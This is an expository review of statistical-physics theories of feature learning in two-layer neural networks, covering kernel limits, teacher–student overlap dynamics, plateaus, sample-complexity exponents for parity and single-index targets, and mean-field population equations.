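# Statistical and mesoscopic theories of feature learning in neural networks

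## Levels of description and the fixed-kernel baseline

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. During training, the network's internal signals, called hidden representations, often come to reflect structure in the task. Researchers call this change feature learning, though they disagree about which measurement proves it. Statistical and mesoscopic theories try to explain feature learning with averages and distributions over many weights or neurons, using tools from the physics of systems with many interacting parts. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, trace the approach to Elizabeth Gardner, who used it to work out how much a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, can memorise.

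These theories propose many quantities to measure inside a network. Some determine how well the network will predict, but others may merely change at the same time as its performance. The main difficulty of the subject is telling the two kinds apart.

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, which goes by the name of two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $N$ hidden neurons has its own vector of $d$ input weights, $w_i$, and computes an activation $\phi(w_i\cdot x)$: a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a nonlinear function $\phi$. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. Output weights $a_i$ then combine the activations into a single prediction:

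$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Before training, the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The variance is $\sigma_a^2$ for output weights and $\sigma_w^2/d$ for input weights, which keeps $w_i\cdot x$ at order one for any input dimension $d$. The training set holds $P$ examples $x_\mu$ with labels $y_\mu$, and the training loss is half the sum of squared errors, $L=\tfrac12\sum_\mu (f(x_\mu)-y_\mu)^2$. The test error is the average squared error on new inputs from the same source.

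### Between the weight list and the test error

Nobody can tell what a network has learned by looking at its weights or its test error. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 101,000 weights. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their output weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) counts this symmetry among the main reasons why so many different weight settings are equally good. Two training runs can therefore learn the same function with weights that look unrelated.

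The test error has the opposite fault, because it doesn't show which parts of the target the network has learned. Suppose the target is the sum of two unrelated parts of equal size, and the test error has fallen to half its starting value. The network may have learned one part perfectly and the other not at all, or it may have learned both, each at 29 per cent of its full strength.

A more useful description of a network consists of a few averaged quantities, called order parameters, whose values suffice to compute the behaviour of interest, such as the test error. Pressure, an average over molecules' impacts on a wall, plays the same role for a gas. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst needs only the pressure, not the molecules' positions.

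Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, give two requirements for summary statistics. They must be few compared with the number of neurons, and a closed set of equations for how they evolve must predict performance throughout learning. The simplest case in the paper is a single neuron with weights $w$ that learns from labels produced by another neuron with weights $w_\star$. For random Gaussian inputs, the error on new data depends only on two numbers, $w\cdot w/d$ and $w\cdot w_\star/d$, however large the input dimension $d$ is.

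A quantity can pass this test for performance without fully describing the network. The usual measure of a hidden layer is its kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs as the average product of their activations over all neurons. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that rotating the whole pattern of activations changes how every neuron responds but leaves the kernel unchanged. An experimenter who recorded single neurons would report a large reorganisation that had no effect on behaviour. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also warn that the kernel of the activations is generally not enough to predict how learning will proceed. That also requires information about the current outputs and a second kernel, which compares gradients.

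Larger networks need coarser descriptions. With only a few hidden neurons, one can list the overlaps, which are the normalised inner products between the weight vectors of pairs of neurons. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, study networks whose width $N$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, so the table of overlaps grows without limit and no longer summarises the network. They give up what they call neuron-wise resolution and follow the distribution of the overlaps. Such a description is mesoscopic, meaning that it is coarser than single weights and finer than the loss.

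### Two ways of training

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step it picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\rm batch}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The random choice of batches makes the path noisy, which complicates the theory. Huang and Deng explain that the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others and that its strength depends on the current weights, so the weights generally do not settle into the simple equilibrium distribution expected from physics.

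Many theories therefore study a cleaner method, noisy gradient descent with weight decay, also known as Langevin training. It uses all the examples at every step, pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ that is equally strong in every direction:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bigl[\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\theta\bigr]+\sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi .$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight decay and $T$, the temperature, sets the noise. Write $E=L+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$ for the loss with the decay term included, and picture a cloud of many networks that all train this way, with density $p(\theta)$. For small steps, the slope of $E$ carries the cloud downhill with a flow $-p\nabla E$, while the noise spreads it out with a flow $-T\nabla p$. The two cancel everywhere when $p$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, that is, when

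$$p(\theta)\;\propto\; e^{-L(\theta)/T}\;\times\; e^{-\lambda|\theta|^2/2T}.$$

In Bayesian statistics, one multiplies a prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before any data arrive, by the probability of the data given the weights. The normalised product is the posterior. In the expression above, the second factor is a Gaussian prior with variance $T/\lambda$, and the first is the probability of the labels if each equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $T$. Long training by this method therefore amounts to drawing weights at random from a posterior. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, match the two expressions term by term and choose each layer's weight decay so that the prior is also the distribution of the initial weights.

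The equivalence holds only if training runs long enough to reach equilibrium. In *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) grant that networks could move very slowly among the many weight settings with nearly zero loss, but they report good support for equilibrium in the quantities that matter here, the outputs and the summed inputs to the neurons. However long training runs, the posterior contains no information about the order in which a network learns things, because the equilibrium does not depend on the path taken to reach it. Helias and colleagues leave out subjects such as curriculum learning for this reason.

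### Infinite width turns the network into kernel regression

The posterior of a finite network is too complicated to compute by hand, because every neuron's best weights depend on what all the others are doing. In the limit of infinite width it becomes simple. Radford Neal described the first step in the 1990s. In the random network before training, the output at any input $x$ is a sum of $N$ independent terms with a factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as $N$ grows. The outputs at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

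$$K(x,x')=\sigma_a^2\,\bigl\langle \phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\bigr\rangle_w ,$$

where the brackets stand for an average over the random vector $w$. Up to the factor $\sigma_a^2$, this is the hidden-layer kernel. A random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and so the infinitely wide random network is one.

Now train it by noisy gradient descent. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs. One can therefore forget the weights and write the posterior directly for the outputs: the Gaussian with covariance $K$, multiplied by $\exp\bigl[-\sum_\mu (f(x_\mu)-y_\mu)^2/2T\bigr]$. Both factors are Gaussian, hence so is the product, and its mean at a new input $x$ is the prediction formula that Ringel and colleagues give:

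$$\bar f(x)=\sum_{\mu,\nu=1}^{P}K(x,x_\mu)\,\bigl[(K_D+T\,I)^{-1}\bigr]_{\mu\nu}\,y_\nu .$$

$K_D$ is the $P\times P$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Labels of inputs similar to $x$ tend to get more weight, and the matrix inverse corrects for similarities among the training inputs. The temperature keeps the fit from following noise in the labels.

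The labels $y_\nu$ appear only once, at the right-hand end. The choice of $\phi$ and the distribution of the initial weights determine $K$, which does not depend on the labels. If one infinitely wide network learns to sort a set of photographs by animal and another learns to sort the same photographs by time of day, their hidden kernels are identical. Helias and colleagues mean this independence from the training target when they say that the limit lacks feature learning.

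Plain gradient descent, without noise or weight decay, leads to almost the same formula. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed this in 2018. Let the weights follow the gradient in continuous time and apply the chain rule to the output:

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\nu)\,\bigl[f(x_\nu)-y_\nu\bigr],\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_\alpha}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_\alpha}.$$

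The function $\Theta$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that corrects the output at $x'$ also moves the output at $x$. The equation holds at any width, but it is of little use when $\Theta$ changes with the weights, as it does in general. In the infinite-width limit, $\Theta$ stays at its initial value and the equation becomes linear. Its solution then converges to the prediction formula above with $\Theta$ in place of $K$ and $T=0$, plus a remainder from the random initial function that averages to zero over many initialisations.

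### How far one weight moves

A rough estimate shows why the kernel barely changes in a wide network. Suppose training shifts every output weight, whose initial size is about one, by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that improves the prediction. The $N$ contributions add up, so the output changes by about $N\delta/\sqrt N=\sqrt N\,\delta$. Training needs to change the output by an amount of order one, so $\delta\approx 1/\sqrt N$ is enough. With 10,000 hidden neurons, each output weight moves by about one hundredth of its size. The summed input $w_i\cdot x$ of each hidden neuron, and hence its activation, also changes by roughly $1/\sqrt N$. Since the kernel is an average of products of activations, its change vanishes as the network widens. This regime, in which the network fits its data although each neuron barely changes, is the fixed-kernel regime, which many authors call lazy.

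This result depends on the factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum, known as standard scaling. With a factor of $1/N$ instead, the same coordinated shift changes the output by only $N\delta/N=\delta$, so $\delta$ has to be of order one at every width, and each neuron must change by about as much as its own initial size. This choice is called mean-field scaling. It is distinct from mean-field theory, an approximation in which each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others. Mean-field scaling also shrinks the random initial output to about $1/\sqrt N$, so the network's output starts close to zero everywhere. The gradient for each neuron is smaller too, so the learning rate has to grow with $N$ to compensate.

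Infinite width alone therefore does not rule out feature learning. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the same division for deep networks. The kernels are static under one scaling of the output, but with a further factor of $\sqrt N$ they evolve in a task-dependent way even as $N$ goes to infinity. In that second limit, theorists track the distribution of neurons with its own equation. Standard scaling at finite width is not always lazy either. The Gaussian argument needs $N$ to be much larger than $P$, and when the two are comparable, data-dependent kernels replace $K$.

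According to Ringel and colleagues, the fixed-kernel baseline's predictions correlate with the performance of real networks well enough to help explain why some architectures work better than others, though the best performance usually occurs at finite width. Seeing what the baseline misses requires a task on which it fails badly.

### Four relevant inputs among a hundred

Sparse parity is such a task. Each input has $d=100$ coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is the product of four of them, $y=x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The learner does not know which four matter. Knowing the values of three of them does not help predict the label, because the fourth is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. As a result, no single coordinate, pair or triple has any correlation with the label.

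The number of ways to choose four inputs from a hundred is

$$\binom{100}{4}=\frac{100\cdot 99\cdot 98\cdot 97}{24}=3{,}921{,}225 .$$

Each choice gives a different product, and any two of these products are uncorrelated over random inputs, so they are 3,921,225 perpendicular directions in the space of functions.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, shows in a few lines why this defeats a fixed kernel. By the prediction formula, whatever the labels are, the learned function is a combination of the $P$ functions $K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_P)$. It lies in a space of at most $P$ dimensions that the training inputs fix before anyone reveals a label. A space of $P$ dimensions can contain $P$ perpendicular directions completely, or a larger number of them in part, but the squared fractions it captures never add up to more than $P$. Averaged over all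 four-input products, the captured share is at most $P/3{,}921{,}225$. To guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every such product, where always guessing zero has error 1, a kernel method needs

$$P\;\geq\;(1-\epsilon)\times 3{,}921{,}225 .$$

An error of 0.1 takes more than 3.5 million examples.

This bound applies to the error averaged over all the products, so a kernel that favoured $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ could have a lower error on that one target. The kernel of a fully connected network doesn't favour any of them. As Ringel and colleagues note, it depends on two input vectors only through their lengths and their inner product, so renumbering the coordinates does not change it. On random training inputs, all 3,921,225 products are therefore equally hard, and with 10,000 examples the expected error on any of them is at least 0.997. For large $d$ the number of products is close to $d^4/24$,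 so the number of examples needed grows as the fourth power of $d$, and doubling $d$ requires about sixteen times as many.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same restriction as a limit on total learnability. It defines the learnability of a target function as its inner product with the function that the regression returns, so that 0 means nothing learned and, for the kernel's own eigenfunctions, 1 means fully learned. Over any complete set of orthogonal targets, the learnabilities add up to at most $P$. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ has learnability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+c)$, where the threshold $c$ falls as data accumulate. On parity inputs the eigenfunctions are products of inputs. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) puts the eigenvalue of a product of $k$ inputs at order $d^{-k}$ for the tangent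 kernel of a ReLU network, so products of more inputs take more data to learn. Most of the total learnability goes first to simpler functions, including 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples unrelated to the label, and whatever reaches the four-input products is spread evenly over nearly four million of them.

The examples contain far more information than the kernel can use. Each label rules out about half of the remaining products, so a program that tried every product would usually find the right one after some thirty examples. Gaussian elimination needs less computation and recovers a parity without label noise from a number of examples of order $d$, according to *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024). Kernel regression could also learn the task from few examples if its kernel used only the four relevant inputs. It would then have just sixteen input patterns to learn, and all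 sixteen appear within about 54 random examples on average. After that, regression at zero temperature would be right every time. The hard part of the task is finding out which four inputs matter, which a kernel fixed in advance cannot do.

Trained networks of finite width can learn which inputs are relevant. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* cites proofs that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of $k$ inputs because hidden neurons align with the relevant inputs, and that the number of examples required scales with a power of $d$ that does not grow with $k$. These proofs establish growth rates but don't give the number of examples needed at a particular $d$, such as $d=100$. Göring and colleagues measured learning at a specific size by training a network with 512 hidden neurons by noisy gradient descent on a four-input parity with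 $d=35$, which allows 52,360 possible products. They tracked how strongly the target product was present in the network's output. This rose smoothly with the number of examples in the infinite-width limit, but in the trained network it stayed at zero and then jumped somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples. By the dimension count, a kernel that weights all the products equally can capture less than 2 per cent of the target with 1,000 examples.

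No kernel that treats the inputs alike can produce a jump that early, so training must have changed the hidden layer in a way that singled out the four relevant inputs. What changes inside a network that learns from so many fewer examples, and does that change cause the lower error?

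## Overlaps between learned and target weights in narrow networks

Both questions are easiest to settle in an artificial test case, where a known network, called the teacher, produces the labels and a second network, the student, trains on them. Because the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can measure how closely each student neuron aligns with each teacher neuron. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyses equations that predict the student's test error throughout training from these alignments alone. The equations hold when the input dimension is large and both networks have few hidden neurons.

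### From millions of weights to a few overlaps

The student has $N$ hidden neurons with weight vectors $w_i$, and the teacher has $M$ with weight vectors $w^\star_n$. Saad and Solla fix every output weight at one and leave out the factor in front of the sum:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad y=\sum_{n=1}^{M}\phi(w^\star_n\cdot x),\qquad \phi(u)=\mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2).$$

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$. The input components are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The student is trained by online, or one-pass, stochastic gradient descent. Each update uses one new example, so the number of updates equals the number of examples $P$.

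An input affects the two networks only through the summed inputs $u_i=w_i\cdot x$ and $v_n=w^\star_n\cdot x$. If $x$ is Gaussian, these $N+M$ numbers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances are inner products of weight vectors:

$$\langle u_iu_k\rangle=w_i\cdot w_k=Q_{ik},\qquad \langle u_iv_n\rangle=w_i\cdot w^\star_n=R_{in},\qquad \langle v_nv_m\rangle=w^\star_n\cdot w^\star_m=T_{nm}.$$

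The overlaps are the covariances of the hidden neurons' preactivations. Covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so two students with the same student–student overlaps $Q$ and student–teacher overlaps $R$ have the same test error even if all their individual weights differ. A student with a million inputs and three hidden neurons has three million weights. If the teacher also has three neurons, six student–student and nine student–teacher overlaps are enough to determine the student's test error, since the teacher–teacher overlaps $T$ never change.

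The inputs need not be exactly Gaussian, because each summed input is a sum of many small independent terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian when $d$ is large. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) states the more general condition that the test error depends only on the joint distribution of the summed inputs. If that distribution is far from Gaussian, the overlaps no longer specify it.

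Saad and Solla define the test error as half the mean squared difference between student and teacher, so their values are half of what the definition in the previous section would give. Squaring the difference produces products of two activations, and for the error function each product has a simple average. If $a$ and $b$ are any two summed inputs with covariances $C$, then

$$\langle\phi(a)\phi(b)\rangle=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{C_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1+C_{aa})(1+C_{bb})}}.$$

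Take one neuron in each network, with both weight vectors of length one. The two squared terms average $1/3$ each, and the test error is

$$\epsilon(R)=\frac13-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac R2 .$$

The student's error is $1/3$ at overlap 0, about 0.17 at overlap 0.5, and 0 at overlap 1. A student that always outputs zero has an error of $1/6$, also about 0.17, so a neuron with a unit-length weight vector and an overlap of 0.5 does no better.

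### The equations of training

The same reduction works for the training process. A gradient step moves each weight vector along the current input,

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{d}\,\delta_i\,x,\qquad \delta_i=\phi'(u_i)\Bigl[\sum_{n}\phi(v_n)-\sum_{j}\phi(u_j)\Bigr],$$

where the bracket is the student's error on this example and $\phi'(u_i)$ is the slope of neuron $i$. Taking the inner product with $w^\star_n$ shows that $R_{in}$ changes by $\eta\,\delta_i v_n/d$. One example hardly matters, but the changes from about $d$ examples add up, and their random parts average out. With time measured as $t=P/d$, the overlaps follow smooth curves:

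$$\frac{dR_{in}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_iv_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=\eta\,\langle\delta_iu_k\rangle+\eta\,\langle\delta_ku_i\rangle+\eta^2\langle\delta_i\delta_k\rangle .$$

The last term comes from the noise of learning from single examples and becomes negligible at small learning rates. All these averages are over the same Gaussian summed inputs, so they depend on the weights only through $Q$, $R$ and $T$. Saad and Solla's companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, works out the averages for the error function. A computer can then solve the equations step by step.

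In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the average gap between real training and these equations is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ over any fixed interval of $t$. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of neurons and bounded activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU. In their simulations with $d=784$ and a four-neuron teacher, single training runs followed the predicted test error closely.

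### The plateau

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student and three teacher neurons, where the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular and of length one. The test error drops quickly, stays almost constant for a long time on what they call a plateau, and then falls to zero. On the plateau, the student neurons are nearly interchangeable. For small learning rates, each has an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher neuron, and all three point along the sum of the teacher's vectors.

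The test error on this plateau is 0.0203. A student that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, so 96 per cent of that error is removed before any student neuron aligns with a particular teacher neuron. This is possible because the error function is nearly linear over most of its typical inputs. A sum of nearly linear neurons is close to a linear function of the summed weight vectors, and neurons that all point along that sum can reproduce it. Only the remaining error requires specialisation, in which each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron.

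The symmetric state is unstable. If a student neuron overlaps slightly more with one teacher neuron than with the others, the excess grows exponentially while its other overlaps shrink. By Saad and Solla's formula, the excess grows by a factor of $e$ about every $22d/\eta$ examples in the three-neuron case. The plateau therefore lasts longer when the student starts closer to perfect symmetry. Saad and Solla drew initial overlaps smaller than $10^{-12}$, whereas random weights would give overlaps of about $1/\sqrt d$. A real network would therefore leave the plateau much sooner than in their curves.

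A student neuron's growing excess overlap with one teacher neuron doesn't change the test error to first order, because the gain on that teacher neuron cancels the losses on the others. The overlaps begin to separate while the error curve is still flat, and this separation later brings the error to zero.

When the student has more neurons than the teacher, its neurons don't always match the teacher's one to one. Goldt and colleagues added noise to the labels and trained only the input weights. With the error-function activation, the surplus neurons fitted the noise instead of aligning with teacher neurons, so the final error rose in proportion to their number. When the output weights of these networks were trained too, the error stayed level or fell with width. ReLU students didn't specialise one to one, and all their neurons kept some overlap with teacher neurons. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics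 of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), which rescales the outputs by the number of neurons, four student neurons split into two pairs, and each pair aligned with one teacher neuron.

### Choosing the best training schedule

Because a few equations can describe the whole network, we can practically calculate how best to train it. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) treats the overlaps as the state of a controllable system. The controls can be the learning rate, the order of easy and hard examples, or the fraction of neurons that dropout switches off at random during training. Optimal control theory then gives the schedule with the lowest test error at the end of training. Other researchers used a similar method in the 1990s to compute optimal learning rates for two-layer networks.

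Mignacco and Mori warn that a schedule which maximises the drop in error at every step need not give the best final result. For example, growth in the excess overlap eventually ends the plateau but brings no immediate drop in error, so such a schedule does not favour faster growth.

### How long the search takes

A single student neuron with the error-function activation has no such plateau. At overlap 0 and unit length, its equation gives $dR/dt=\eta/\pi$, so the overlap starts growing immediately. For some other activation functions the growth rate at overlap 0 is zero, and the Hermite expansion distinguishes the two cases.

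The Hermite polynomials begin with $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=z$, $\mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z$. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the product of two different ones averages to zero, so they act as perpendicular axes for functions of $z$. An activation function has the expansion

$$\phi(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mu_\ell=\langle\phi(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\rangle ,$$

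where the numbers $\mu_\ell$ are its Hermite coefficients. In the error function, the linear term alone holds about 95 per cent of the mean square, which is why the three-neuron plateau is so low.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, use this expansion to write the error of one student neuron with one teacher neuron as a power series in their overlap. With unit lengths and half squared errors, it is

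$$\epsilon(R)=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,(1-R^\ell).$$

The information exponent $k$ is the smallest $\ell\ge1$ for which $\mu_\ell$ is not zero. It is 1 for the ReLU and the sigmoid, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, and 3 for $z^3-3z$. Small changes to a function can alter its exponent. For example, removing the linear term from $z^3-3z$ lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.

Near overlap 0 the error falls only as $R^k$, and its slope, which drives the learning, is proportional to $R^{k-1}$. Random weight vectors start with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, so for $k=3$ the starting slope is of order 0.0001. The equation $dR/dt\approx c\,\eta R^{k-1}$, with $c$ a constant, then gives the time to reach a sizeable overlap:

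- For $k=1$ the growth rate is constant, and about $d$ examples suffice.
- For $k=2$ the growth is exponential, and covering the distance from $1/\sqrt d$ takes about $d\log d$ examples.
- For $k\ge3$ the time is about $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$, which means $P\approx d^{k/2}/\eta$ examples.

In the last case the learning rate cannot stay fixed as $d$ grows. Over $P$ steps, random errors in the gradient add up to about $\eta\sqrt P/d$, which must stay below the initial overlap of $1/\sqrt d$. So $\eta$ can be at most about $\sqrt{d/P}$, and substituting this value into $P\approx d^{k/2}/\eta$ gives $P\approx d^{k-1}$. Ben Arous and colleagues prove these three rates, up to logarithmic factors, for a version of the algorithm that keeps the weight vector at length one. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to standard stochastic gradient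 descent.

For every exponent above 1, the student uses nearly all its data to reach a first sizeable overlap. In Ben Arous and colleagues' experiments with $d=3{,}000$ and the function $z^3-3z$, runs from random weights used up to 90 million examples, most of them to reach that first overlap. When the student started with an overlap of 0.5, it converged within 1.5 million examples.

### Targets with several parts

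The information exponent describes only the first escape from random weights. A target that depends on several inputs may require several escapes, and *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines a leap exponent that measures the hardest of them. For inputs of $\pm1$, the target can be written as a sum of products. In any ordering of these products, each one adds some number of new inputs, and the leap is the smallest possible value, over all orderings, of the largest number added. For Gaussian inputs, $\mathrm{He}_k$ of a single input counts as $k$, so with one relevant direction the leap equals the information exponent.

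The four-input parity $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 4 because a neuron has to learn all four inputs at once. The sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has leap 1. Its first term gives an immediate gradient towards $x_1$, and once a neuron has a large weight on $x_1$, the product $x_1x_2$ gives a usable gradient towards $x_2$. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online training takes about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, or $d^3$ for the parity and $d$ for the sum. A fixed kernel does not benefit from the simpler terms, so it needs on the order of $d^4$ examples for either function.

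In a simulation with $d=100$ and 300 hidden neurons, the error on a target with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs fell in drops separated by plateaus. The proof covers a narrower case, with Gaussian inputs, targets made of nested products, and the two layers trained one after the other.

Part of the proof shows that when a narrow network learns a target consisting of a single product, its hidden weights must align with the relevant inputs for the error to be low. If training of the hidden layer stops slightly too early, before this alignment, no choice of output weights can bring the error noticeably below that of guessing zero.

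For parity, the predicted number of steps rises with the number of relevant inputs. This seems to conflict with the proofs that *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* cites, where the power of $d$ does not grow with that number. Details of the setting can matter greatly. Abbe and colleagues note that a network can learn the parity of all $d$ inputs efficiently if its initial weights are random signs, but not necessarily if they are Gaussian.

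### Reused examples and structured data

These exponents apply to training that uses each example once. But if training reuses an example, the first update shifts the neuron's summed input on that example by about $\eta\,\delta_i$, since $|x|^2$ is close to $d$. Because $\delta_i$ contains the label, the second gradient depends on a nonlinear function of the label, as if the labels had been transformed beforehand.

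Transforming the labels can make a hard target easy to learn. The function $z^3-3z$ is uncorrelated with $z$, but its cube is correlated with $z$, since the average of $(z^3-3z)^3z$ is 324. Cubing the labels thus lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can reach. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives it as 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), training that uses each example twice can learn any polynomial of one direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the learning rate is suitable. Otherwise, the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) describes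 an earlier result that smoothing the loss, instead of transforming the labels, lowers the requirement to about $d^{\max(1,\,k/2)}$ examples.

Transforming the labels does not help with even functions such as $z^2$, because their exponent cannot drop below 2. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked whether using all the examples at every step helps. It does not help for plain $z^2$ with a loss that measures the correlation between output and label. Training then fails with fewer than about $d\log d$ examples, because the labels have no upper limit and a few extreme ones dominate the gradient. If the function levels off at large values, about $d$ examples are enough, while one-pass training still needs $d\log d$. This saves a factor of about $\log d$, which is only about 7 for a thousand inputs.

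Input structure also matters. Zhou and colleagues cite results in which correlations between the relevant variables, or a few input directions with unusually large variance, lower the effective exponent and speed up learning. When the learner chooses its own inputs, as in *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the information exponent no longer predicts performance. An exponent computed from the target function alone is therefore a poor guide to how much data a network needs on real, structured inputs.

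### Too many overlaps

The overlap equations lose their advantage as networks widen. With $N$ neurons in both student and teacher, there are $N(N+1)/2$ student–student and $N^2$ student–teacher overlaps, so the total grows as the square of the width. The total is 15 for three neurons and 1,500,500 for a thousand. If the input also has a thousand dimensions, the student has only a million weights, fewer than the number of overlaps.

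## How a population of neurons evolves during training

One way to avoid the growing table of overlaps is to stop tracking which neuron is which. The order of the hidden neurons has no effect on the output, so it is enough to know how many neurons have weights near each possible value. Write $\theta=(a,w)$ for one neuron's output weight and input weights together. A network is then a cloud of $N$ points in the space of possible $\theta$, and in a very wide network the cloud becomes a smooth density $\rho(\theta)$. Under mean-field scaling, which divides the output sum by $N$, the prediction is an average over this density:

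$$f_\rho(x)=\int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\rho(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Four groups independently studied how this density moves during training, and all published in 2018.

### Each neuron follows the remaining error

Moving one neuron changes the output by only $1/N$ times the change in $a\,\phi(w\cdot x)$. For the squared test error, the gradient that acts on a neuron is therefore proportional to the slope of

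$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\bigl\langle\,[\,y-f_\rho(x)\,]\;a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\bigr\rangle_x .$$

The bracket $y-f_\rho(x)$ is the whole network's current error. The potential $\Psi$ is low wherever a neuron's output would correlate strongly with that error. Each neuron moves downhill in $\Psi$ with velocity $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)$ if the learning rate grows with $N$, as mean-field scaling requires, and the unit of time absorbs the constant factors.

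Training moves neurons but never creates or destroys them, so the number in any region changes only when some cross its boundary. The flow of neurons is their density times their velocity, $-\rho\nabla\Psi$, and the density falls wherever more flows out than in:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)\bigr).$$

The same kind of equation describes dye carried by a river, but here the neurons also affect the flow that moves them. When neurons move, the network's prediction changes, which changes the remaining error and therefore the potential for every other neuron.

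For simple targets, the density needs few variables. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) treats a target that depends on a single direction and follows only each neuron's output weight $a$ and its overlap $s$ with that direction. In high dimensions, the remaining parts of random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two neurons with overlaps $s$ and $s_1$ have an overlap of about $ss_1$ with each other. The overlap of each neuron then follows

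$$\frac{ds}{dt}=a\,(1-s^2)\Bigl[V'(s)-\int a_1s_1\,U'(ss_1)\,\rho(a_1,s_1)\,da_1ds_1\Bigr],$$

where $V(s)$ is the average product of the label with the activation of a neuron at overlap $s$, and $U(q)$ is the average product of two activations at overlap $q$. The first term is the pull of the target, and the integral subtracts what the rest of the population already contributes. However wide the network is, this equation needs only a distribution over two numbers.

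### When the population finds the best network

The test error is a convex function of the density. If a network takes half its neurons from network A and half from network B, its output is the average of the two outputs, so its squared error is at most the average of their squared errors. Averaging the weights of A and B neuron by neuron does not guarantee this bound.

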